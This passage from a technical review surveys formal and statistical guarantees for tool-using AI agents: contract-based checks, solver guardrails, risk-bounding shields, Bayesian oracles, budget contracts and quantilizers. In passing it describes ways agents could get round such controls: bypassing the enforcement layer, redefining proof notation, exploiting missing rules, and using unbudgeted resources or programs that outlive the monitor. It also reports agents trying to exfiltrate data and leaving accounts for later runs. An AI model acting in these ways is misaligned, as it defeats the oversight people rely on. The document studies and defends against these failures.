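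The deadline is a clause requiring that the date be no later than day 30 while the contract is running. The commitment theorem therefore implies that either settlement or termination begins on time, even if the agent does nothing. It doesn't guarantee that the bank completes the transfer.

### What must be trusted

The theorems rely on the system around the agent and assume nothing about the agent's goals or honesty. The table lists the paper's seven assumptions, with an example of how each could fail. Three of them are needed to extend the theorems from the Airlock's records to the real world.

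| Assumption | What must be true | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only correct proofs | A bug lets a false proof through |
| Coverage | Tool models include every state a call can produce | A booking adds a fee that the model left out |
| Start and control | The contract starts with its clauses satisfied, and control preserves them | Control begins the refund on day 31 |
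| Execution integrity | The Airlock runs exactly the call that the proof is about | Someone changes the hotel after the check |
| Fidelity | The records remain a true description of the world | A hotel cancels a room that the records still list as held |
| Adequacy | If true records satisfy the clauses, the world is safe | The family wants taxis within the limit, but the records omit taxis |
| Isolation | The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent finds a saved card and pays a hotel directly |

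Isolation allows the same guarantee to cover every agent, however hostile. A capable agent would have more reason to attack this assumption than any other, because an agent that got around the Airlock could act without proofs.

Sound checking is not enough if the checker is given the wrong statement. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case where agents exploited changes to notation in a system that accepted Lean proofs. An agent could, for example, redefine the symbols so that the required statement becomes "true", then prove that. The Airlock therefore has to form the statement itself from the agreed definitions.

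### From a kept contract to a safe trip

By itself, the commitment theorem is about what the Airlock's tools report. To connect those records to actual events, Ciliberto and colleagues write w for the state of the real world and ρ(w, s) for "s is a valid description of w". Fidelity means that ρ holds when the contract starts and that every operation preserves it. Adequacy means that

ρ(w, s) ∧ C(s) ⟹ Safe(w)

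where Safe is a formal statement of the protection that the parties want. With these two conditions and isolation, the theorem extends from the records to the world, and Safe holds from the start of the contract until it closes.

For the budget, the argument uses three amounts for each payment j: the amount a that the merchant has charged, the spending limit u that the payment provider has set, and the amount r that the Airlock has reserved in its own ledger. The records are valid if, for every payment,

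aⱼ ≤ uⱼ ≤ rⱼ

Adding up all the payments shows that total charges are at most the total reserved. The budget clause keeps the total reserved within €2,000, so total charges stay within €2,000 too.

The Airlock must make each reservation before it instructs the provider. If it recorded spending only when receipts arrived, the agent could order three €900 rooms while the ledger still showed zero. The Airlock must also be the only way to issue payments, and the provider must never charge more than the amount reserved. If the provider allows a 5% overrun, the Airlock has to reserve €945 for a €900 room. Under these conditions, the reservations still cover charges that arrive after the contract has closed.

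Bookings are less certain, because the hotel may still cancel a room after a digital signature has shown that the confirmation came from the booking service. The family can be sure that the agent has reached the goal in the real world only if the hotel honours its confirmations and none of them has expired when settlement begins. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend that the parties record who is responsible for each of these assumptions, what evidence supports it and what happens if it fails. The parties can also agree to accept a risk that nobody can remove.

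Much of this work is reusable. A proof that the Airlock always reserves money before paying can serve many contracts with different budgets, as long as the same conditions apply and other tools don't interfere.

### What has been built and tested

Ciliberto and colleagues have published a Lean version of PC2 with formal definitions, machine-checked proofs and explicit assumptions. This gives good reason to believe that the theorems follow from the assumptions, but the proofs can't establish that a particular hotel honours its bookings. The paper covers one agent under one contract and leaves agents that share resources, such as a budget, to a second paper.

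The paper reports no trial with agents. The travel session is an illustration, and its proof scripts are schematic. Ciliberto and colleagues say an evaluation should measure whether contracts capture what people want, whether agents find proofs in time, and how much useful work they complete at what cost. It should count rejected calls as well as violations, because a system can avoid all violations by rejecting every call.

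Results for other checks on individual actions suggest that a check's usefulness depends on what happens after it rejects an action. In the guardrail experiment mentioned earlier, blocking alone left very few tasks safely completed. Dantas and colleagues also describe Agent-C, which steers a model towards a permitted call while it is writing the call. Agent-C raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. PC2 gives the agent the reason for each rejection but, unlike Agent-C, requires a proof for every call.

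### Safe in some case or safe in every case

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, propose a simpler check that they call "executable proof-constrained actions", or ePCA. The agent doesn't have to supply a proof. It describes its action in a structured form, such as a transfer of 200, and fixed software translates the form into a formula. A *solver*, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, then examines

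s ∧ j ∧ Φ

where s is the current state, j the action and Φ the safety rules. If the solver finds suitable values, the action runs. If it establishes that there are none, the guardrail blocks the action.

Wu and colleagues tested this on simulated money transfers with a daily limit of 500. Some runs included attempts to split a large payment into small ones or to raise the limit without permission. With the five models that produced valid runs, the guardrail blocked all of these attempts and no legitimate transfers. A rule-based check that looked at each call in isolation was right only 50% of the time with four of the five models, and the accuracy of a language model used as a judge ranged from 43% to 100%. The solver took an average of 0.44 milliseconds, compared with about 15 seconds for the judge. Wu and colleagues present the tests as illustrations of the mechanism, so the perfect scores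 don't show how well it would work in a real company.

The formula itself has a more basic limitation. It tests whether an action is safe in *some* case, while PC2 requires it to be safe in *every* case. Suppose €1,000 is left in a budget and a room costs €980 plus a fee of between €0 and €50. A solver can pick a fee of €10, which gives a total of €990, and approve the booking. The hotel may then charge €50. To make sure that the booking is safe, the solver should look for values that *break* the rules,

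s ∧ j ∧ ¬Φ

and the guardrail should approve the action only if none exist.

The two tests agree when the state and the action allow exactly one outcome. If the fee is known to be €10, only one total is possible, and it either satisfies or breaks the rules. Wu and colleagues assume that every action has a single outcome, and they give the solver fixed numbers for the state and the action. Under these conditions, their theorem that every reachable state obeys the rules is correct. If an action has no possible outcome, the tests disagree again, because no values can satisfy or break the rules. PC2 therefore requires both that an outcome exists and that every outcome is safe.

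It is easy to allow a second outcome by accident. One of Wu and colleagues' safety rules permits a changed daily limit only if the agent's privilege level is at least 10. Their published description of the action that changes the limit gives the new limit and the money spent, but doesn't state that the privilege level stays the same. From that description alone, a solver could set the new privilege level to 10 and approve the change for an agent at level 1. The paper's proof uses the old level, and the guardrail blocked such attempts in the tests, so the software presumably fixes the value. Still, one missing equation could let unauthorized changes through without any error message. If the guardrail instead searched for values that break the rules, the same omission would make it reject legitimate changes, which someone would soon notice.

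Few tool calls in the open world have only one possible outcome, because websites time out, prices change and people reply in unexpected ways. So ePCA in its published form is best suited to actions in closed systems, such as transfers between a company's own accounts.

### Weeks of action without a verified plan

The commitment theorem has no horizon T, so it covers a week of 10,080 calls as fully as a session of ten. This is because each proof needs only the current view and the next call. For a budget, the proof on day 30 can be as short as the proof on day 1, since the running total contains all the relevant history. If a clause depends on more of the history, the state must include it, and proofs may become harder. Soteria, by contrast, has to verify every revised plan.

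However, the assumptions must hold for the whole period. If a payment provider occasionally exceeds its limit, that small risk accumulates over a long run, just as the risk of an agent's own failures does.

An invariant also doesn't guarantee progress. Suppose the agent books the first two nights for €900 each. Every clause holds, but only €200 is left, and the cheapest suitable hotel for the third night costs €260. The agent can no longer reach the goal unless prices fall or it can cancel a booking. When the contract expires, the Airlock refunds the €300 fee, which is separate from the travel budget, but the family could still owe €1,800 for two nights of a trip they can't complete.

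A stronger clause could prevent this. If the agent had to keep €300 in reserve for each night it had not yet booked, the first €900 booking would pass, because €900 plus €600 is €1,500. The second would fail, because €1,800 plus €300 is €2,100. The reserve helps only if a suitable room for €300 is still available when the agent needs it. Someone also has to foresee the problem in order to write the clause, whereas checking a plan for all three nights would have revealed it if the prices were known in advance.

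Wu and colleagues' second experiment shows an agent getting stuck in this way. They told Kimi K2.5 to smuggle confidential data from a company's internal network to the internet. The rules let the agent read the data but then permanently blocked its session from connecting to the internet. It read the data in round 6, tried several workarounds and gave up in round 12. The rules prevented the theft as intended, but they would also block an honest agent that opened a confidential file and then needed to look something up online.

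Harm that no clause covers can go unnoticed. The travel contract doesn't require the three hotels to be in the same city, so the agent could book rooms in Rome, Oslo and Lisbon and still collect the fee. It could also choose a partner hotel rated 7 over a cheaper one rated 9, and a hotel could write its description to get a higher rating from the model that scores it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guardrail shows only that an action breaks none of the stated rules, and that an agent could exploit a missing rule.

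Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that other AI systems could look for such gaps before anyone signs, by searching for absurd outcomes that satisfy every clause and asking the parties whether they would accept them. After signing, both parties can read the Airlock's log of its readings and of every call it accepted. The family might spot the Oslo booking in that log before they travel, but the Airlock would not alert them, because the booking passed its checks.

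## Can the risk of a long task be bounded when the environment is uncertain?

PC2's Airlock lets a call through only if every result in the tool's model satisfies the contract, however unlikely some of those results are. Many useful actions can't pass that test. Suppose a supplier writes that its bank details have changed. The message is probably genuine, but a fraudster may have sent it, and a firm that never paid into a new account would soon run out of suppliers. For cases like this, researchers replace "the agent never causes harm" with a weaker statement:

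P(the agent reaches an unsafe state within T steps) ≤ ε

For the invoice task, T might be 120 and ε might be 1%. The time limit is essential, because any constant risk per step adds up to near certainty if the run never ends. To prove the statement, we need to know how likely each result of each action is, and nobody knows this exactly.

### A certificate computed from logs

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) estimates these probabilities from logs that agents already keep. It first reduces the agent's situation to a few true-or-false facts. For the invoice agent, these could be "the supplier's bank details have changed", "someone has confirmed the change by phone" and "money has gone to a fraudster". Three facts give eight possible states, and the four in which money has gone to a fraudster are unsafe. The actions are types of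 tool call, such as "pay" or "ask for confirmation". One action, HALT, hands control to a person and ends the task safely.

For each pair of a state and an action, an engineer lists the states that could come next, and the logs show how often each of them did. Since such estimates are always somewhat wrong, Baheri and Wei work with all the probabilities that the data can't rule out. They measure the distance between two sets of probabilities by adding up the absolute differences for each outcome, and allow any distance from the estimate up to

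β = √[ (2/n) × ln( (2ᵏ − 2) × R / δ ) ]

Here n is the number of observations of the pair, k is the number of listed outcomes and R is the number of pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probabilities for all R pairs lie within each pair's radius of its estimate. The term 2ᵏ − 2 is the number of groups of outcomes whose estimated combined probability could be wrong.

The logs come from an agent whose choices depend on what has already happened. For example, it may stop using a tool after a failure, so the number of observations depends on the results. Baheri and Wei therefore fix n for each pair before looking at the data and use exactly the first n observations. If a pair has fewer than n, they allow any probabilities over its listed outcomes.

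A *shield* is a program between the agent and its environment that lets through only permitted actions. This one has a list of permitted actions for each state, always including HALT. To bound the risk, Baheri and Wei work backwards from the end of the task. Let V_j(s) be the bound on the probability of harm from state s with j steps left. It is 1 in every unsafe state and 0 after HALT. With no steps left, it is 0 in every safe state. Otherwise,

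V_j(s) = max over a, max over q, of Σ q(s′) × V_{j−1}(s′)

where a is any action the shield permits in s, q is any set of probabilities the data allow for that action, and the sum covers the listed next states s′. The first maximum picks the worst permitted action and the second picks the worst probabilities. Finding the worst probabilities is easy: take up to β/2 from the least dangerous outcomes and give it to the most dangerous. The amount is β/2 because each shift counts twice in the distance, once where probability falls and once where it rises.

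The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs,

P(harm within T steps from s) ≤ V_T(s)

for every starting state and every agent that acts through the shield. If V_T is at most ε at the start of the task, the shield meets the firm's limit.

### Why a new model doesn't need a new certificate

The recursion assumes the worst permitted action at every step, so it doesn't depend on the agent's habits, goals or abilities. A new language model can do no worse than the recursion assumes. The logs also remain valid, provided the environment responds to an action in the same way regardless of which agent takes it. For example, a bank's software processes a €900 transfer identically for the old model and the new one. Being able to reuse the recursion and the logs is useful when developers replace their models every few months.

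By contrast, *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns how a particular agent tends to move between states, so its estimates mix the agent's choices with the environment's responses and become outdated when the agent changes. Certifying its predictions for household tasks would take between 530 and 100,000 recorded runs, but the experiments used 30. Stopping the agent whenever the predicted chance of staying safe fell below 90% cut unsafe outcomes from 40.6% to 2.6%, but it also cut task completion from 59.4% to 10.4%.

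### One hundred risky payments

Suppose the invoice agent has 200 state-action pairs, each with four possible outcomes, and 10,000 observations of each pair. The firm wants 99% confidence, so δ is 0.01. The radius is

β = √[ (2/10,000) × ln(14 × 200 / 0.01) ] ≈ 0.05

Paying into a changed account has four listed outcomes: the supplier gets the money, the bank rejects the payment, the connection times out, or a fraudster gets the money. In the logs, the fraudster never got it. The recursion can still move 0.025 of probability to that outcome. If the agent can try again after each of the other three, the bound is

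V_j = 0.025 + 0.975 × V_{j−1}

This gives 2.5% after one step, 22% after ten and 92% after a hundred. By the same formula, the firm would need about 630 million observations per pair to reduce the hundred-step figure to 1%.

The formula is quite loose for rare outcomes. If something never happens in 10,000 tries, we can conclude with the same overall confidence that its probability is below about 0.001, rather than the formula's 0.025. But even a bound of 0.001 per step allows a total risk of 9.5% over a hundred steps and almost 100% over a week of one call a minute.

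The shield therefore has to forbid actions that can lead directly to harm, or at least stop the agent from repeating them. It could permit payment into a changed account only after confirmation by phone, if the engineer is willing to leave fraud off the list of outcomes for confirmed payments. If no permitted action has an unsafe state on its list, V_T is zero for every T, and "no harm so far" is an ordinary invariant. Alternatively, the firm could record whether the agent has already made an unconfirmed payment, and permit one only if it hasn't. The risk would then stay at 2.5% however long the task lasted.

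### Two costs of a longer task

When some risk remains, the certificate becomes less informative as T grows. Baheri and Wei prove that, if the logs cover every pair the shielded agent can reach, the certificate exceeds the true worst-case risk by at most an amount proportional to T/√M, where M is the number of logged episodes. Each step can add an error of up to β, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations. A task ten times as long therefore needs about a hundred times as many observations per pair for the same accuracy.

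The second problem comes from reducing everything to a few facts. The theorem assumes that, given the current facts and the action, earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next. Suppose fraudsters become more active after the agent replies to a suspicious email, and no fact records such replies. Two situations with the same recorded facts then carry different risks. If the probabilities for two such situations can differ by a distance of up to η, the bound rises by up to Tη/2. With η at 0.001, this adds 0.05 over a hundred steps. Over a week of 10,080 calls it could add more than 5, which would make the bound useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

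Baheri and Wei check for such hidden dependence by testing whether the next state still depends on the previous one. In a simulated file system, they found no dependence in any of the 15 pairs with enough data. When they removed an important fact, the test detected the problem in 4 of 7 pairs. The test can't establish that η is as small as 0.001, because randomly shuffled data from the same file system produced differences as large as 0.20. It also covers only the previous state, so it could easily miss the effect of an email sent three days earlier.

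### What the experiments found

To build a shield, Baheri and Wei start by permitting every action, then forbid one at a time until the risk bound is below ε. They first forbid actions that add a lot of risk but that a competent agent rarely needs. This always produces a certified shield, since one that permits only HALT has zero risk, but it may not produce the least restrictive one.

The first test of the method used a grid of 49 cells with a dangerous block in the middle, where the true risk could be calculated exactly. Moves sometimes slipped, and each task lasted 16 steps. A shield built from 12,000 episodes had a certified risk of at most 7.2%, while the true worst case was 0.9%. The true risk was also below the certified bound for all 200 shields later built from fresh data, 100 at each of two sample sizes. However, the shield from 12,000 episodes limited the agent's freedom by forbidding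 about half of all state-action pairs.

The file system was closer to real agent work. The agent had to get confirmation and then change a file in a protected directory. It could cause harm by giving itself write access before confirmation and then changing or deleting something, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending a message. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a careful agent that did neither, so they contained no examples of these harms.

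A simpler shield treated the estimated probabilities as exact, so it gave the unseen dangers a probability of zero. It certified zero risk and blocked no actions, and an adversarial agent caused harm in every test. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) also found that shields guaranteed safety when they allowed for estimation error, but not when they were built from best estimates alone. Baheri and Wei's shield blocked about four of the 96 state-action pairs, and the careful agent still succeeded 99% of the time. The shield's certified risk was 0.00, which suggests that blocking those actions removed every listed route to harm.

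They then put seven controllers behind the same shield without recalculating it: the careful scripted agent, and three small Qwen2.5 language models at two randomness settings each. Each controller ran 150 episodes, and in 39 of these a planted instruction told the agent to delete the production logs and email them out. When the shield blocked a call, the model could try something else. The table gives the published results for five of the seven.

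| Controller | Unsafe, no shield | Unsafe, shield | Success, no shield | Success, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, more random | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

None of the 1,050 shielded episodes ended in harm. The 3B model did better with the shield because it went back for the confirmation it had skipped after the shield blocked its attempt to give itself access. The smallest model repeated the same forbidden call until the shield halted it.

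These results are good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold, but much weaker evidence about whether they hold elsewhere, because Baheri and Wei designed both environments. The file-system tasks were also limited to ten executed calls. Such short tasks are typical of the field, where Dantas and colleagues found that guarantees from runtime monitoring covered only single steps or short horizons.

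### What could fail over several weeks

The theorem assumes that probabilities are fixed, so an action has the same chance of each outcome on day 30 as in the logs. But banks update their software, suppliers go bankrupt, and fraudsters change their methods when the old ones stop working. More data from last year doesn't fix this and may make the firm more confident in the wrong numbers.

**Complete lists of outcomes.** The guarantee breaks if a list omits a possible outcome, though adding extra outcomes is always safe. The shield handled a danger missing from the logs only because the engineer had listed it. The results of a call such as "send email" depend on what the recipient does, so a complete list might include harm for almost every message, and the shield would then forbid the agent from sending email.

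HALT is harmless in a ten-call file task, but an agent that has worked for two weeks may be halfway through moving a database or may have promised a payment due tonight. Stopping then would leave that work unfinished, and the person who takes over may need hours to understand the situation. The recursion leaves out these harms because it assigns HALT a risk of zero.

### When software can't recognise harm

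The shield also needs software that can tell whether each fact is true. It's easy to check whether a file is in a protected directory, but "this email contains private information" requires judgement, and an AI model making that judgement will sometimes be wrong. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows how to choose a threshold for a fallible judge by testing it on known violations. To keep the risk of a whole task of T steps below ε, the judge may miss at most a fraction ε/T of violations at each step. For a 1% limit over a week of 10,080 calls, that is about one violation in a million.

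Current data fall far short of this standard. Ray tested 23 judges with a target of 5% for a single step, and the calibrated threshold blocked everything for all 23. A calibration with m known violations can't certify a miss rate below 1/(m + 1), and Ray's set had only 35 violations, split in half for each test. A target of one in a million would need about a million known violations. Calibrating on whole episodes avoids dividing by T, but each example is then a complete week-long run.

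An attacker can make the judge miss more violations. When Ray added a short claim of an administrator's approval to the judge's input, the miss rate at a fixed threshold rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. If an attacker can raise the miss rate by some margin, the bound for the whole task can rise by up to T times that margin.

Blocking an action also changes what the agent tries next. When Ray reran 389 tasks with a fairly permissive judge, the judge prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded before, but 22 others succeeded only with the judge in place. Logs from an unguarded agent therefore don't reliably predict how it will behave with a guard. Baheri and Wei's bound avoids this problem because it doesn't require predicting what the agent will choose.

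### Weighing several theories of the world

A more ambitious approach allows for uncertainty about how the world works, as well as about the numbers in a given model. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to consulting a committee whose members each have a theory, one of which is true. A theory's weight depends on how plausible it was at first and how well it has predicted the data since. Before each action, every theory gives a probability of harm.

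Suppose the invoice agent wants to pay into a changed account, and the guardrail rejects actions with more than a 1% chance of harm. There are three theories:

| Theory about changed bank details | Weight | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Almost always genuine | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| Occasionally fraudulent | 0.09 | 2% |
| Mostly fraudulent | 0.01 | 60% |

The weighted average is 0.87%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the payment. But if the second or third theory is true, the real risk is above the limit. Bengio and colleagues instead use the highest estimate from any theory that is still credible. They rank theories by weight and keep a theory if its weight is at least α times the total weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α at 0.05, the guardrail keeps the first two and uses 2%. With α at 0.005, it keeps all three and uses 60%. The guardrail rejects the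 payment in both cases.

They prove that if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's initial weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true chance of harm from any action never exceeds the highest credible estimate. This holds because one divided by the true theory's weight does not increase on average as data arrive, so the probability that the weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ.

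This confidence doesn't decline as the task gets longer, and it doesn't require independent data. However, the result bounds the risk of each action separately, so the total risk still accumulates.

The other difficulty is excessive caution. If the true theory started with a weight of 1 in 1,000 and the firm wants 99% confidence, α must be below 1 in 100,000. A theory that almost everyone considers absurd could then be enough to block a payment. Nobody knows the true theory's initial weight, and there is no guarantee if it was zero. The paper also gives a less cautious rule for independent data, which picks the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm. That rule is safe after enough observations, but the theorem doesn't specify how many are enough.

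In their experiment, an agent chose repeatedly among ten options, and an episode ended in an "explosion" if the reward was too high. With very small α, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed about as well as the simple average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment considered only 1,024 theories. Bengio and colleagues list two open problems: calculating efficiently with realistic theories, and agents that learn to exploit errors in the risk estimates.

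Later research has concentrated on the system that makes the estimates. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events without pursuing goals, and which could check agents' actions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, bound the probability that training produces a predictor that dangerously underestimates harm. They multiply the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the training objective equally well by the factor by which training could increase that share. They argue that both numbers are small but don't prove it for an actual system.

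This claim about a method is narrower than the 2024 result in one respect, because it defines safety by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the available data, whereas the earlier theorem bounds harm under the true theory. It does not cover agents built on top of the predictor or honest mistakes caused by missing data. These exclusions are serious for a firm that wants to run an agent unsupervised for a month.

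### Certifying only part of a world model

Bounding the risk of a task may not require an accurate model of the whole environment. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies whether an agent understands the particular transitions its task depends on, such as picking up a key and opening a door. It proves that, within a broad class of agents, every imperfect agent will do arbitrarily badly on some sufficiently complicated goal. A guarantee for all goals is therefore hopeless, but one for selected transitions may be possible.

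Their test resembles asking someone to bet on a coin. If a person would rather bet on exactly four heads in ten throws than on exactly three, they must think the chance of heads is above 4/11. Lu and colleagues offer the agent similar pairs of goals, such as making a transition succeed exactly three or exactly four times, and infer its estimate from the action it takes first. With n attempts per goal, and an agent whose success rate on these goals is at least a fraction 1 − d of the best possible, the inferred probability differs from the true probability p by at most

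1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2d)] + d × p(1 − p) / (1 − 2d)

For n = 100, d = 0.01 and p = 0.5, the error is at most 0.008. In a maze with 625 positions, the agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at certified transitions. On a similar task at transitions that had failed certification, it often got stuck in loops.

To certify that the agent has the right probability, the tester must already know the true one from a simulator or from logs. Lu and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone can't supply this knowledge, because where an agent performs poorly, a wrong model of the world can make the same behaviour look competent. They call the method a "scoped" audit.

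The method is better suited to predicting success than to preventing harm. To open the door, an agent needs to understand only the route to it, but it can do damage anywhere it can go, so a safety certificate has to cover every place it can reach, including those the task doesn't require. A strict shield makes this easier, because the gap between Baheri and Wei's bound and the true risk depends only on the state-action pairs that an agent behind the shield can reach.

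## What do limits on resources, optimisation and planning horizon guarantee?

A safety certificate needs some description of how actions change the world, but a limit on the agent can need much less. For example, software can count tool calls without knowing what any of them does. Engineers can limit the resources an agent uses, how hard it searches for the best option, or how far ahead its training rewards it for planning. Each limit should reduce the damage from an agent with the wrong goal, but they work in different ways, and longer tasks affect them very differently.

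### A contract with a budget

In late 2025, two agents in a four-agent research system got stuck in a loop of asking each other for clarification. The loop ran for eleven days and cost $47,000 because nobody had set a budget or a stopping rule. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) uses this case to argue that every agent should work under a formal contract with seven parts, C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ). T is a time limit, not a number of steps. The table applies the definition to the invoice agent.

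| Part | What it sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | What the agent receives | Forty invoices |
| O | The form and minimum quality of the result | A list with a payment reference for each invoice |
| S | The tools and skills it may use | Read, pay and file, but not delete |
| R | A maximum for each resource | 500,000 tokens, 200 tool calls, €5 in fees |
| T | Start time and duration | From 09:00, for up to eight hours |
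| Φ | Weighted success criteria and a pass mark | Every invoice paid or referred to a person |
| Ψ | Events that end the contract regardless of success | A resource runs out, or the firm cancels |

A *token* is a word or part of a word, and developers measure and charge for a model's work in tokens. The contract ends when any one resource runs out, the time is up, or the agent hits an error it can't recover from.

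An agent may hand parts of its job to sub-agents with contracts of their own. Their budgets may not add up to more than the parent's:

Σ Rᵢ ≤ R_parent

The same rule applies when a sub-agent creates further agents, so by induction the total budget stays within the original however many agents there are. Ye and Tan suggest keeping 10% to 15% in reserve and returning any budget a finished agent leaves unused to a shared pool.

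The agent sees its remaining budget in its prompt, but models often overrun limits that are stated only in the prompt. A separate monitor therefore adds up the agent's consumption after each action and halts the agent when it reaches a limit, whether or not the agent cooperates.

### Counting after the fact

In Ye and Tan's largest experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems while another tested it and asked for changes. The contract limited the pair to 50,000 tokens and three rounds per problem. Without it, they had six rounds and no token limit. The contract cut average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The pair solved 37 problems (52.9%) with the contract and 42 (60.0%) without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

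The published variance implies that no run under contract used more than about 30,000 tokens, so the 50,000-token limit never took effect. The savings must have come from the limits on rounds and calls, and from reminders of the budget in the agents' prompts.

A second experiment tested the rule about sub-agents. A coordinator divided up to 100,000 tokens among three agents for each of 50 research topics. The reported "zero violations" means that its allocations never exceeded the total, but in one run an agent did exceed its own limit. It had used 56,000 tokens by the time the monitor halted it, 40% more than the 40,000 it was allowed. Ye and Tan cite this halt as evidence that enforcement works. However, providers report how many tokens a call has used only when the call ends, so a monitor can block the next call but not the one in progress.

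Software can enforce a strict limit if it knows the most that one call can use. If B is the budget, c the amount used so far and m the maximum for one call, a new call may start only if

c + m ≤ B

With a budget of 40,000 tokens and calls of up to 16,000, the agent could not start a call after using more than 24,000. If it makes several calls at once, the software has to set aside 16,000 tokens for each. Some of the budget will therefore often go unused.

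Tight limits also reduce quality. On 50 logic puzzles, agents solved 86% when they had 90 seconds and could reason at medium length, but 70% when they had 30 seconds and no extended reasoning. But a limit can help an agent finish. In one of 24 crisis communication tasks, an agent without a contract kept evaluating its draft and never submitted it, while the agent with a contract submitted its draft.

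### Spending the same budget twice

Even if the allocations add up, agents on different computers can overspend. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example in which a user authorises two payments and a coordinator allows workers A and B one each:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost.
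3. The coordinator waits, concludes that A has crashed and takes back A's unused permission.
4. The coordinator gives that permission to B, which makes a second payment.
5. A's original payment, which was only delayed, goes through.

The user has now made three payments when only two were authorised, although the allocations never added up to more than two. A longer wait wouldn't solve this, because the coordinator gets no reply whether the payment has failed or is late. A shared pool of returned budgets, like the one in Agent Contracts, is safe only if the returned amount is really unused.

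Zhu and Wang's protocol represents permission to spend as credits, each with exactly one owner. Delegating a credit takes it away from the parent. Before a worker sends a payment, its database records a reservation for the most the payment could cost, tied to that payment, its recipient and a unique key. A gateway between the agents and the outside world checks the reservation and accepts each key only once. A repeated request returns the original result instead of making a second payment.

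When no reply arrives, the reservation stays charged. The worker gets the credit back only with proof that the payment never happened and that the gateway will refuse it from now on. A receipt turns the reservation into a recorded expense, and if nobody can ever find out what happened, the protocol writes the credit off. In the example, A's permission would stay charged after the lost reply, so B could not use it. At every moment, the ledger satisfies

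available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

where "quarantined" credits belong to requests that may already have taken effect.

A broken network connection causes a similar problem. If two groups of agents lose contact while both records show one payment left, both can spend it. Zhu and Wang show that a shared credit can't safely remain available to both sides, so somebody has to assign it to one of them beforehand. As a result, an agent with no credit of its own may wait indefinitely while another has credit to spare. When work is merged, two branches may also pass references to the same credit to a reviewer, which must not count it twice.

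Zhu and Wang prove that spending under the protocol stays within the issued budget if its assumptions hold. Spending never exceeded the budget in their tests, which included deliberate crashes, repeated messages and late payments. The tests also detected a deliberately faulty version that refunded credits after a timeout. These results are evidence only about the accounting, since Zhu and Wang have not tried the protocol with commercial AI models or in a working business.

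### What a cap doesn't limit

A cap on consumption limits harm only if the harm each unit can do is also limited. If one unit can cause at most h of harm, a budget of B units can cause at most B × h. This bound works well for money, because each euro spent takes at most one euro from the account. PC2 uses this fact when it requires a proof for every payment. There is no useful value of h for tokens, because a command that deletes a customer database may take fewer than twenty tokens, while a harmless 300-page report takes far more.

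Zhu and Wang's budgets can also count actions more closely tied to harm, such as disclosures to a particular recipient or changes to a live system. A limit of 20 changes is better than no limit, but one change could still erase the customer table. Limiting permissions prevents this more directly. If the contract's skill set S leaves out deletion, and the software enforces S, the agent's budget for deletions is effectively zero.

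A cap on calls does limit the total risk, because it fixes the horizon. If the risk is at most 1 in 10,000 per call, whatever happened before, a cap of 200 calls keeps the total risk to at most 2%. The firm loses this benefit if it renews the budget every morning, since the total risk then grows with the number of days.

The cap also has to cover every resource the agent uses. An agent could sign up for a free cloud account, find a saved password, or schedule a program that keeps running after the monitor has halted the agent. Zhu and Wang's theorem doesn't apply to actions that bypass the gateway. In the UK AI Security Institute's July exercise, one agent left accounts for later ones, and a fresh budget for each run would not have counted them. The risk probably grows with an agent's ability, because a more capable agent can find more resources that the cap leaves out.

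### Choosing a good option instead of the best one

A budget limits the resources an agent uses but not how cleverly it uses them. Some researchers would limit the agent's search for the best plan. Suppose the firm tells its agent to shorten the time suppliers wait for payment. The fastest method might be to skip the checks on changed bank details, and an agent that looks for the highest score would choose that method.

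The economist Herbert Simon observed that people with limited time and knowledge *satisfice*, or accept an option that is good enough. An agent could do the same by accepting any method with an average wait below five days. But skipping the checks also gets the wait below five days, so this rule gives the agent no reason to keep them. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raises the related objection that a satisficing agent might build another agent that seeks the highest possible score, since this is a very effective way to reach any threshold.

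Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the *quantilizer* to avoid these problems. It starts from a reference distribution D, which gives the probability of each action under some behaviour people already trust, such as how the firm's clerks act. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of the remaining actions at random, with probability proportional to D. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best 10% of what clerks would do. With q = 1, it imitates them, and as q approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary maximiser over the actions clerks might take.

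The safety guarantee follows from one fact. Nothing becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D. If c(a) is the hidden cost of action a, and no cost is negative, then

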